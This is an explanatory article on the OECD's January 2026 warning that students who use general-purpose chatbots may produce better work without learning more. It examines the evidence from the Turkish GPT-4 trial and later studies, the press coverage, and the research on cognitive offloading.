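# The OECD's January 2026 warning on school chatbots: cognitive offloading, mental effort and learning

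## What the OECD said in January 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. It advises their governments and runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In January 2026 the OECD (2026) published the *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a report on generative artificial intelligence in schools and universities. It warned that students who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT in place of their own thinking may produce better work without learning more, and may have weaker skills in the long run. It also reported that AI can improve learning when a teacher or developer has planned its use for that purpose.

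### Authorship and status

The OECD launched *Digital Education Outlook 2026* in Paris on Monday 19 January, as Spain's Ministry of Education announced in *Presentación oficial del informe Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). The report is the third in a series and the first of the three to focus only on generative AI. According to Vincent-Lancrin (2026) in *Using Generative AI in Education*, a lecture given in Hong Kong, the 2021 edition covered the frontiers of AI and other technologies in education, and the 2023 edition covered the digital infrastructure that countries provide and how they govern it.

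The OECD economist Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin led the project and edited the book. He wrote the opening overview with Quentin Vidal, an OECD analyst. Of the other twelve chapters, seven are by outside researchers, four are interviews that Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal conducted with specialists, and the last one is by Vincent-Lancrin and Dominique Guellec.

Dragan Gašević and Lixiang Yan wrote the outside chapter that bears most directly on the warning. Gašević also co-wrote two of the experimental studies that the overview cites in support of the warning, including the 2025 paper by Fan and colleagues with "metacognitive laziness" in its title. In another chapter, Ryan Baker and colleagues describe an AI teaching assistant they built. This is ordinary in a volume written by experts, but it means that some contributors were reviewing their own work.

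The warning in OECD (2026) is a judgement by OECD staff and invited researchers about research that is still at an early stage, not an agreed position of governments. According to a disclaimer in the front matter, the Secretary-General takes responsibility for publishing the book, and its opinions and arguments "do not necessarily reflect the official views of the Member countries". The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation produced the book. The centre's governing board chose the initial ideas and commented on the manuscript, and Korea and England helped fund it.

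### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or code, usually in response to a request called a prompt. Other AI systems mostly predict, classify or recommend. Schools used such systems long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, for instance to estimate which students might drop out.

Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also distinguish general-purpose tools from educational tools, which are designed only for teaching and learning. The OECD overview gives examples of all four combinations of the two distinctions, some of which follow.

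| | Non-generative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Translation software; speech-to-text | Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek; image and video generators |
| Educational | Intelligent tutoring systems such as ASSISTments; early-warning systems; simulations | AI tutors such as Khanmigo and Socratic Playground; teaching assistants such as JeepyTA |

An intelligent tutoring system is software that models what a student knows and adapts its problems and hints accordingly. The OECD's warning is about the top right-hand cell, and its hopes are mostly for the cell below it.

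The same underlying model can belong in both of those cells, because a developer can turn a general-purpose model into an educational tool by fine-tuning it (partly retraining it on material relevant to teaching) or just by giving it standing instructions on how to answer students. The "educational" label is based on the designer's intent and doesn't guarantee results. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal raise the possibility that "self-declared" educational tools underperform.

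The argument also relies on a distinction between task performance and learning. Task performance is the quality of a student's work while the student has help. Learning is a lasting change in knowledge or skill, which shows when the student later remembers the material or applies it to a new problem without help. For example, a chatbot can improve a student's essay but leave the student no better at writing one without it a few days later.

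To tell the two apart, researchers prefer a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance. If chance alone decided who practised with a chatbot and who practised with a textbook, the groups should differ beforehand only by luck, and researchers can credit a clear difference afterwards to the chatbot.

Such trials often report the difference as an effect size. In its usual form this is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely individual students spread around the average:

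$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI group averages 3 points more than the control group. The effect size is 0.3, which would move a student from the middle of the control group to about its 62nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. In a note to one chart, the OECD calls effects below 0.2 small and those between 0.2 and 0.6 medium, and in a note to another it calls an effect of 0.63 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's older rule of thumb puts "large" at 0.8, so an effect called large in the OECD's overview may not count as large elsewhere. The percentages that newspapers took from the report give the change relative to the control group's average score, and nobody can convert them into effect sizes without knowing the standard deviation.

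### How many students use chatbots

Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal had no authoritative international data on students' use of generative AI when they wrote the overview, so they relied on national surveys. In Estonia, a 2024 survey of about 16,000 students found that 74% of lower secondary and 90% of upper secondary students used AI tools to support their studies. A representative Swiss survey of 8- to 18-year-olds from the same year found that about 8% of primary pupils, 30% of lower secondary students and half of those in general upper secondary education used the tools at least once a week. When the OECD included less frequent use, the share in general upper secondary education rose to about 70%.

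The German figures in the overview come from a survey of more than 23,000 university students, of whom 94% had used AI in 2025 and 65% used it daily or weekly. The respondents came from a limited set of subjects, including engineering, psychology and German studies.

The OECD's argument depends more on how students use AI tools than on how many have tried them. A survey of about 7,000 people aged 12 to 17 in seven European countries asked how they used AI to learn outside school when no teacher had told them to. It found that 56% used it to get information, 45% to have terms and concepts explained, and 31% to get complete solutions to tasks. Only 20% used it to plan their learning and track their progress. Estonian students most often gave better scores, easier tasks and saved time as their reasons for using AI. Asking for information or explanations resembles consulting an encyclopaedia.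 The warning is chiefly about asking for complete solutions, which was already common in 2024, although most students did not do it.

The international data arrived in September 2026, with the results of PISA 2025. Most students now use chatbots for schoolwork, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026). The test covered 760,000 students, according to Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026), far more than any of the surveys the OECD had in January. Students who used AI daily had lower science scores, El Mostrador reported, while those who used it once or twice a week did about as well as non-users, according to Hong's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (2026). The OECD cautioned that these results do not prove causation. Students who already struggle may turn to a chatbot more often.

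### The warning and its other half

The OECD stated its warning most briefly on the report's web page, where it wrote that offloading cognitive tasks to general-purpose chatbots "creates risks of metacognitive laziness and disengagement", which "may deter skill acquisition in the long run". Cognitive offloading is using any outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands, such as writing a shopping list instead of remembering the items. Metacognition is planning, monitoring and judging one's own thinking, and metacognitive laziness is leaving that work to an AI tool.

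The OECD hedged each claim in that sentence. It described student laziness and disengagement as a risk of offloading, and said they "may" hold back skill in the long run. It had little evidence on long-term effects, and Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledged that most current results come from "very short interventions". The OECD was similarly careful about the evidence on exams. It wrote that students with general-purpose tools produce better work than their peers, but that this advantage disappears, and "sometimes reverses", once they have to work without the tools.

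Immediately after the warning, the OECD said that educational tools designed or used with a teaching purpose "tend to show sustained improvements in learning". It gave the examples of group work in which AI strengthened students' argumentation and inexperienced tutors whose students learned more when the tutors had an AI assistant. The report's subtitle is *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education*, and most of its chapters describe such uses. The OECD hedged the positive claim with "tend to", which is no stronger than the hedges in the warning.

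OECD officials sometimes dropped the hedges when they restated the message. In a blog post of January 2026, the OECD described what can happen "when AI removes the productive struggle essential for learning" (effort on a hard but manageable problem that itself produces learning). Two months later Schleicher (2026), the organisation's director for education and skills, reused much of the post in *Using AI for education, not against it*, an opinion piece for China Daily, but omitted the "when" and wrote that "GenAI removes the productive struggle essential for learning." This wording implies that the tool removes the struggle however a student uses it, although Schleicher also repeated that tools built for learning show more promise.

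In the report's editorial, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann simplified a finding about Turkish school students who had practised with GPT-4. He wrote that their practice results improved by 48% with a standard chatbot and 127% with a tutoring version, but that students did 17% worse once they lost access. According to the report's overview, the 17% drop applied only to students who had used the standard chatbot. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

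### "Intellectual laziness" and the press

Many readers learned of the warning from a story by the German news agency dpa, which opened by reporting that AI may "lead to laziness and disinterest". GovTech's *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less* carried the story at length, including the OECD's own sentence on metacognitive laziness and, lower down, the findings in favour of educational tools. Its headline left out those favourable findings, as did the headline of The Sunday Guardian's *Better results, less learning* (2026). When The Star's *AI chatbots can improve student performance* (2026) reran the story in March, its headline described students as becoming "inefficient", a word with no equivalent in the OECD's sentence.

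Other outlets worded the findings differently. Tremolada, in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*, a machine-translated article from the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, called the Turkish result "a cognitive doping effect" and said learning collapsed without the algorithm, though the subheading was about AI's enormous potential to help students and teachers. In Turkey, Atagün's article was headlined *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in its summary *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, changed "creates risks of" to "can lead to".

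Some coverage presented both the benefits and the risks. Digital Watch did so in its headline, *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*. RTÉ's *Warning over uncritical AI use in education* warned only about uncritical use and reported the benefits in the text.

The expression "intellectual laziness" is Education Today's own. *GenAI Does Not Automatically Lead to Learning* (2026), the Australian trade magazine's article dated 20 January, opens by calling it the big risk of generative AI. Later, where the article follows the OECD's text closely, it uses "metacognitive laziness". The OECD's web page, the overview chapter, the blog post and Schleicher's article also use that term, and none of them uses "intellectual laziness". The overview comes closest when it refers to other researchers' notion of a "lazy" use of generative AI, which describes a way of using a tool.

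The substitution changes the claim because intellectual laziness sounds like a trait, a general unwillingness to think, and invites moral judgement of the student. Metacognitive laziness is something researchers can look for in a record of a student's work, for example by seeing whether the student checked the chatbot's suggestion before pasting it in. Even a diligent student who spends an hour refining an essay with a chatbot could show it.

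### The argument in five premises

The OECD did not set its case out as a formal argument. Its claims lie scattered over the web page, the executive summary and the overview, but they fit together, and in order they run like this:

1. General-purpose chatbots raise students' task performance.
2. Part of that gain comes from handing over thinking that the task was meant to elicit.
3. Handing it over reduces students' monitoring of their own work, their motivation and their engagement.
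4. Students need that effort to build lasting skill.
5. Tools designed for teaching, or used for it, can preserve the effort.

The OECD concluded that students who rely on general-purpose chatbots risk being less skilled than their work suggests, and that schools should therefore steer AI use towards tools and tasks designed for learning.

The OECD did not attribute every performance gain from a chatbot to cognitive offloading. Its overview describes an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some of them after receiving ideas from a chatbot. Those who received ideas earned better ratings for creativity and writing, but all the participants wrote their own stories, and Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal concluded that offloading did not explain the benefit. The problem arises when students use a chatbot to avoid "the cognitive effort that educational tasks are designed to elicit". The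 point of assigning an essay on the causes of a war, for example, is the selecting, ordering and doubting that a student must do to write it.

The premise groups together monitoring, motivation and engagement, which can change independently. In the executive summary, the OECD wrote that "metacognitive engagement", which it described as the mental effort that turns answers into understanding, drops when students depend too heavily on generative AI. On the web page it used the word "disengagement", which dpa rendered as "disinterest". A student may enjoy working with a chatbot but check nothing, so evidence for one of these effects is not automatically evidence for another.

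Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal drew on learning science to argue that shortcuts avoid the productive struggle that lasting knowledge requires. The OECD went further in its blog post, listing stamina, deep reading, sustained attention and perseverance among the things that might suffer. Losing these general capacities would be much more serious than forgetting a method for solving equations.

If learning requires effort, handing the thinking to a chatbot is enough to make a student learn less from one assignment, even if the student stays keen and attentive throughout. The claim about monitoring and motivation explains how the damage could spread to later assignments. A student who has stopped checking will not notice the gap, and one who has lost interest will not try to close it, so a shortcut taken once can become a habit. The words "in the long run" depend heavily on that step. Teachers might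 miss the problem because the performance gain makes the homework look better than before.

The OECD held that students can use AI and still make the effort learning requires, either because of the tool's design or because of how a teacher has them use an ordinary chatbot. It therefore rejected keeping AI away from learners. It recommended an order of priority in which education builds independent thinking and foundational skills first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. Vincent-Lancrin said more bluntly in the Hong Kong slides that students must learn to think before they learn to prompt.

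## Doing a task well and learning from it

Few researchers dispute the OECD's first premise, that general-purpose chatbots improve students' performance on tasks. The worry is that students may know no more afterwards, or even less. To check that, researchers need to distinguish doing a task well from learning from it, and psychologists worked out a way to do this long before chatbots existed.

### How to tell them apart

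*Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a lasting change that supports retention and transfer. Retention means keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months or years (Pan and Bjork, 2020), and transfer means using it in situations that differ from the lesson. Teachers can observe only performance during instruction, which Soderstrom and Bjork call "often an unreliable index" of learning.

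Doing a task well and learning from it can each happen without the other. Early experiments on animals and on motor skills showed that learning can happen without any visible change in performance. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the opposite example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and later cannot recall or apply the material.

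Suppose two students, Ruth and Daniel, hand in equally good essays on the causes of the First World War. Ruth spent two evenings choosing between causes, drafting and cutting. Daniel asked a chatbot for a draft and tidied it up. Both essays deserve the same mark, because the mark is for the essay. A month later the teacher sets an essay on the causes of the French Revolution, in class and without devices. Ruth's essay is close to her earlier standard. Daniel knows a fair amount about the revolution but cannot turn it into an argument.

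The new essay separated them because it came later and nobody had help. If Daniel had kept the chatbot, his mark would again have measured him and the chatbot together. If the teacher had set the original question again the next morning, he might have got by on what he remembered of the chatbot's draft. Daniel could also have learned from using the chatbot. Reading a good essay closely is one way to learn to write one, and a student who asks a chatbot why one cause should come before another may learn a lot. The essay Daniel handed in can't show whether he learned in either of these ways.

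### The trial in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, applied this kind of test to chatbots in a randomised controlled trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. They first circulated the results as a working paper titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in 2025. The 48%, 127% and 17% in the OECD's editorial come from this trial.

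In the autumn of 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions with about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. (The OECD's overview lists six sessions, but both the working paper and Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, list four.) The sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. The students practised on teacher-written problems, then sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually similar to one in the practice set.

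Only the practice differed between groups. Some classes worked with their notes and textbook, as usual. Others had a laptop with either a standard chatbot built on GPT-4 (GPT Base) or a tutoring version of it (GPT Tutor). The researchers assigned whole classes to these conditions, which amounted to assigning students at random because the school had filled its ordinary classes at random. The main analysis left out the honours classes, which the school had filled differently. Independent graders marked the papers. Practice and exam both counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right however they could, as with ordinary homework.

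To estimate the differences, Bastani and colleagues fitted a regression of this form, once for the practice scores and once for the exam scores:

$$\text{score}_{ics} = \beta_1\,\text{Base}_c + \beta_2\,\text{Tutor}_c + \beta_3\,\text{GPA}_i + \text{fixed effects} + \varepsilon_{ics}$$

The score is for student *i* in class *c* and session *s*. Base equals 1 for classes with the standard chatbot and 0 for all others, and Tutor does the same for classes with the tutor chatbot. GPA is the student's average grade from the year before. The fixed effects control for differences between sessions, graders, year groups and teachers, so β₁ and β₂ are the gaps in score between each chatbot group and comparable students who had no chatbot. The table shows the control group's average scores out of 100, and the other two rows are those averages plus the estimated gaps.

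| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Standard chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor version | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

The 17% loss applies only to the standard chatbot, as the OECD's chart shows, although Cormann's sentence in the editorial reads as if both versions caused it.

The 17% figure is a rough estimate. The loss was 5.4 points out of 100, with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 point to 10. The preregistered simple comparison of averages gave a loss of 3.5 points, and including students who had skipped the opening survey gave 6.9. All three estimates were statistically significant.

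Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the loss into an effect size of −0.19. That is small by the convention in the OECD's chart note, but most educational interventions have small effects. Contractor and Reyes cite a median of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials, and the Turkish students lost nearly twice that after replacing their usual practice with a chatbot.

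Students sat the unaided exam in the same 90-minute session as their practice, on similar problems. This weakness matters more than the width of the interval because, by Soderstrom and Bjork's standard, the exam provides little evidence about retention or transfer. After a month, the gap might have widened, or the students who had practised from textbooks might have lost their advantage.

### What students typed, and what came back

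One of the practice problems asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For the standard chatbot, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student through the solution and to follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT-4 typically gave students the answer if they asked for it.

The instructions for the tutor version were much longer. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask for the student's work so far before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to reveal the full solution. They also supplied the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps leading to it, and mistakes that teachers expected, such as taking the slope of the original line to be 2 when it is 2/3. The tutor would tell students whether their answers were right, which probably helps explain how it could more than double practice scores while withholding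 solutions.

Students with the standard chatbot most often wrote "What is the answer?" In the last session, 36% of their opening messages on a problem asked for the answer and another 26% just repeated the question. Only 9% asked for help in solving it. Students with the tutor version also began by pasting in questions, but by the last session 24% of their opening messages were attempts at an answer and 22% were requests for help. They sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the tool.

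The standard chatbot often gave students wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues tested it ten times on each of the 57 practice problems, using the same question each time. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and copied from it. They tested whether students did badly in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods, by comparing problems on which it failed often with problems on which it failed rarely. Its errors of method lowered practice scores, but there was no sign that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems, as they should have if students had learned the wrong methods. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much. High-school students can usually spot an arithmetic mistake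 if they read the working, so many of them seem not to have read it.

That is a reasonable reading, though the data don't rule out some harm from the errors. There was weak evidence that arithmetic slips carried over to the exam. On problems where the chatbot made no mistakes, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points and no longer statistically significant, while the practice gain was about 36 points, as large as the tutor version's. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. If copying caused the exam loss, their accuracy would make homework look even better without improving exam results.

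The switch from laptops to paper can't alone explain the loss. The control group both practised and sat the exam on paper, while the other students had to put their laptops away for the exam. But students with the tutor version also lost their laptops, and they did about as well as the control group.

The trial does not show which part of the tutor version protected learning, because it did not test the parts separately. The tutor withheld solutions from students, but it also had correct solutions to work from and teachers' advice on common mistakes. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", and Dolan warns against concluding that well-designed AI can never improve on ordinary practice.

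### False mastery

Students did not recognize how the chatbots had affected their learning. After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked them how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the standard chatbot rated both about as highly as the control group did, despite scoring lower. Those who had used the tutor version thought they had done better than the control group, but they had not. When asked how much exam time they would trade for AI help, students with the standard chatbot offered about 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and those with the tutor version offered about 3.7 minutes more.

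The practice papers would also have misled teachers, because both chatbots made it harder to spot the students who needed help. The chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but in the exam the gap was as wide as in the control group.

The OECD report includes a diagram of this problem, which it calls a "mirage of false mastery". The idea is that assisted work gives students and teachers the impression of a skill, but the impression lasts only as long as the assistance. The assisted work looks much the same whether the student's own ability has risen a little, stayed the same or fallen. The work itself may be excellent, and "false" refers only to what people conclude from it about the student.

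In a trial with about 1,600 university students, Darvishi and colleagues (2024) gave students AI assistance while they wrote comments on one another's work. According to Yan and colleagues, the comments improved significantly, but the improvement diminished once the students lost the assistance. This is a useful addition to the evidence from mathematics, because people might be expected to pick up the skill of giving feedback from repeated prompting. The result is milder than the Turkish one, in which students ended up worse than those who never had assistance. Here, the fading gain means that students learned less from the assistance than their comments suggested. Dragan Gašević co-wrote the paper on the trial, the article by Yan and colleagues, and the OECD chapter on skills, so the three sources are not independent.

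### What the positive studies measured

Unlike these trials, many other studies seem to show that generative AI helps students a great deal. Deng and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools in schools and universities in a meta-analysis. They reported an average effect on academic performance of *g* = 0.7 (Hedges' *g*, an effect size corrected for small samples), which would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 76th percentile.

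Yan and colleagues object that Deng and colleagues set out to study "student learning" but reported "academic performance". They think the 0.7 probably reflects success on the immediate task. If students write an essay with ChatGPT and researchers grade it, the grade partly reflects ChatGPT's work, and averaging dozens of such grades still doesn't measure learning. Yan and colleagues made this point in a short commentary and did not re-sort the 69 studies by whether students had AI during the test, which would be needed to settle the question.

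*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between types of measurement tool, or between short and long interventions. This seems to count against Yan and colleagues, because if assisted output had inflated the results, one might expect the choice of measure to matter. But a questionnaire and an exam are different tools even if students have AI for both, or for neither, so comparing tools may not test the distinction they care about. A non-significant difference between subgroups is also weak evidence that the effects are the same.

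Contractor and Reyes compared estimates of the effect on learning from 13 randomised experiments and got an average of 0.18, about a quarter of Deng and colleagues' figure. The two collections differ in more than what the researchers measured, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to assisted output. On average, students in these experiments still learned slightly more with AI, though the Turkish result for the standard chatbot was among the exceptions.

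Even when a study tests learning properly, comparing students who use ChatGPT with students who don't may not show why one group learned more. The ChatGPT group may get more explanations, quicker feedback, more time on the subject or the novelty of a new tool. Any of these could explain a gain, and a good textbook or a patient classmate might have provided the same benefit. The educational psychologist Richard Clark made this objection to studies of teaching media in 1983, arguing that the method of instruction produces the learning and the medium only delivers the instruction. Joshua Weidlich and colleagues have since applied his argument to research on ChatGPT.

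A study can avoid the objection by keeping the method the same and changing who provides it. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% without any. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly. So written help of this kind can work whether ChatGPT or a tutor writes it, which is roughly what Clark would have predicted. The experiment provides very little evidence about a student alone with a chatbot, who can ask for the answer instead.

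Clark's objection applies to findings of harm as well as benefit. The Turkish trial supports only the narrower claim that practising with a tool that gives solutions on request can harm learning. It does not show that AI in general does so, since the same model, GPT-4, produced a loss under one set of instructions and none under another.

### Is working well with AI a skill of its own?

All of this depends on the unaided test being the one that counts, which is disputable. Adults work with tools, as accountants do with spreadsheets. If graduates will have AI available for the rest of their lives, schools should arguably care about how well they perform with it, and an exam without AI would not test them under the conditions they will face. The OECD partly accepts this view. In its overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal write that the Turkish students with the tutor version had improved their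 AI skills, and that general-purpose tools are worth using in class partly because students will meet them at work.

Bastani and colleagues say chatbots differ from calculators, which reduced the need for arithmetic, in two ways. Chatbots cover a much wider range of intellectual work, and they are unreliable, so users must be able to check their output. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani worried that people who rely on the tools won't build the "fundamental skills to be able to use these tools effectively".

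The argument that chatbots are unreliable and so need a competent supervisor has weakened somewhat since 2023, at least for school mathematics, because a chatbot that is nearly always right needs much less supervision than one that is wrong half the time. The other part of the reply, that someone still has to decide what to ask for and whether the answer fits the purpose, is stronger. It is hard to see how a person could make those decisions in a subject they don't understand.

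The practice scores in Turkey also suggest that the students were not exercising a skill at working with AI. Their scores with the standard chatbot fell when it made mistakes, even ones they could have caught. Students who were good at working with AI would have caught some of those mistakes, so the scores mostly measured GPT-4's performance.

The trial could have tested the opposing case by adding a final exam in which everyone had AI. That would have given evidence on whether practising with the chatbot or learning from the textbook better prepares students to work with AI. Without such an exam, the disagreement is about which skills people need to have without AI's help. Reading, basic mathematics and the ability to follow an argument are strong candidates, because people use them to learn everything else, including how to judge what a chatbot tells them.

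### Later trials

The most direct challenge to the Turkish result comes from Contractor and Reyes, who studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the groups could use any generative AI and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen, with no tutoring instructions. The other groups could search the web and use the library, but not use AI. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, also without help.

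Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, an effect size of 0.27. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. The essay results were almost the reverse of Daniel's. While students had AI, their essays were hardly better than the control group's, but a week later, writing without it, they did better on style and relevance to the question.

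The chatbot was an ordinary one, and students took the test later and unaided, so it measures learning better than the Turkish exam did. But the experiment was small, and its immediate test had only five questions. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often during that immediate test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The findings of the two trials can both be right. Students in Turkey were meant to learn a procedure by carrying it out, but the chatbot could do it for them. At Middlebury, the aim was to understand an unfamiliar topic, and a chatbot that explains the topic adds to the reading. The students also used the chatbots differently. More than half of those with AI access at Middlebury asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and about a third had it draft text. Students who mainly used it for explanations kept their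 gains on the test a week later. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

This last comparison fits the OECD's argument, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access but let students choose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

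Evidence from the workplace tends to suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Like the Turkish students, the engineers were learning to do something that the AI could do for them.

Sungu and new colleagues returned to school mathematics with a much larger trial. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All the students used the same practice software, with videos, feedback and worked solutions, and a random half also had an AI tutor designed not to give direct answers. This removes much of Clark's objection, because everyone had the same materials. The researchers also required some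 students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so that copying one answer would not be enough. The students took a test about a week later.

Students with the AI tutor got through fewer problems but recovered better from mistakes. Among students who had to answer three problems in a row correctly, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed test question for the first exercise they had practised. They scored no higher on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. This three-point difference was only marginally significant, and it was about as large as the benefit of having practised the exercise at all.

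## Cognitive offloading: handing mental work to a tool

A Turkish student who pasted a problem into the standard chatbot and copied out the reply had offloaded the algebra. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading* defines the term as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental work. Examples include counting on fingers, tilting one's head to read a sideways label and putting a dentist's appointment in a phone. People do this all day, and it isn't bad by definition.

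The OECD's second premise is about a narrower case, in which students hand over the thinking that the task is meant to elicit. The OECD overview blurs this distinction by treating metacognitive laziness as "a way of describing" cognitive offloading. Students can offload work without being metacognitively lazy. For example, a student might plan a lab report carefully, decide to spend the time on the reasoning and let a spreadsheet draw the graph.

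### From a judgement to a gap in memory

Offloading starts with a judgement. Before Daniel, from the earlier example, asked a chatbot to draft his essay, he would have had some idea of how long the essay would take him, how good his own version would be and how good the chatbot's would be. Risko and Gilbert put such estimates at the centre of their account. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of AI and human skill, that people often get these guesses about their own minds wrong. For example, someone who underrates their memory will write down things they would have remembered anyway.

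Once Daniel delegates, his essay improves, but he later remembers less of it because he didn't do the selecting and rehearsing that would have fixed it in memory. He may also misjudge what he knows. In an experiment by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. Anyone who mistakes information from a tool for their own knowledge has little reason to go back and learn it.

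The best-known evidence that offloading weakens memory is a 2011 study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, which reported that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later. Researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate parts of that work, so Margondai and colleagues cite it as history rather than as evidence. Other papers from 2026 still cite it without the caveat. There is little doubt that people remember less of what they store elsewhere, at least for simple information such as phone numbers. It is less clear how far this extends to reasoning.

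### What generative AI adds

A notebook stores a list and a calculator multiplies, but the person still decides what to write down or multiply. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) argue in *Learning by Chatting?* that earlier digital tools mostly supported narrow, low-level tasks like these, whereas generative AI can also take over synthesis, comprehension and reasoning, and sometimes planning and decisions. A student writing about the causes of a war can have a chatbot find the causes, rank them, defend the ranking and write it up.

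The student can also keep some of this work. In 1993, the psychologist Gavriel Salomon distinguished two ways of sharing mental work with a tool, and *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026) applies his distinction to chatbots. In a division of labour, the tool does one part of the thinking and the person does another. In a shared activity, both work on the same part, as when a student interprets a paragraph and asks the chatbot to check the interpretation. Salomon expected a division of labour to let less skilled people take on new activities but to slow the growth of the skills they handed over. A student using a chatbot can switch between the two arrangements from one message to the next.

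### Which effort matters

If all mental effort produced learning, teachers could improve any lesson by printing the worksheet in a faint font. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s, explains why this would not work. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, so a lesson has to fit within a tight limit. In the version that Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas published in 1998, three loads compete for the space:

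$$L_{\text{intrinsic}} + L_{\text{extraneous}} + L_{\text{germane}} \le \text{working-memory capacity}$$

Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many things a learner must consider at once. Solving 3x + 7 = 22 is hard for a beginner but easy for someone who sees the steps as a single routine. Extraneous load comes from the way a lesson presents the material, for example when the key to a diagram is on another page. Germane load is the effort of building knowledge, such as noticing that each step in solving the equation undoes an operation. Sweller later stopped counting germane load as a separate quantity and treated it as the working memory a learner devotes to the material. The practical advice was still largely to remove extraneous load and leave room for the rest.

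A chatbot can remove any of these. It can save a student from searching through badly organised web pages, but it can also do the student's thinking. Poquet and colleagues note that freeing up capacity does not guarantee that students will use it to understand the subject. Students may just finish early.

The theory also implies that struggle does not always help learning. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra beginners could learn more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by solving equivalent problems themselves. A full solution from a chatbot is in effect a worked example, but its value depends on whether the student studies it. The Turkish students failed to notice simple arithmetic slips, which suggests that many of them did not study the solutions.

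### Calculators, satnavs, spell-checkers and summaries

This suggests asking whether a student has handed over the work that the lesson is meant to teach, though that is hard to judge with actual tools.

In a lesson on rearranging equations, a calculator that works out 391 ÷ 17 removes a distraction, but some calculators also have a "solve" function that takes over the rearranging. Arithmetic that is incidental in this lesson becomes part of the skill in a later one on factorising. To factorise x² + 5x − 84, a student has to find two numbers that multiply to −84 and add up to 5. Someone who knows the multiplication tables soon thinks of 12 and −7, while someone who has always used a calculator has to search for them.

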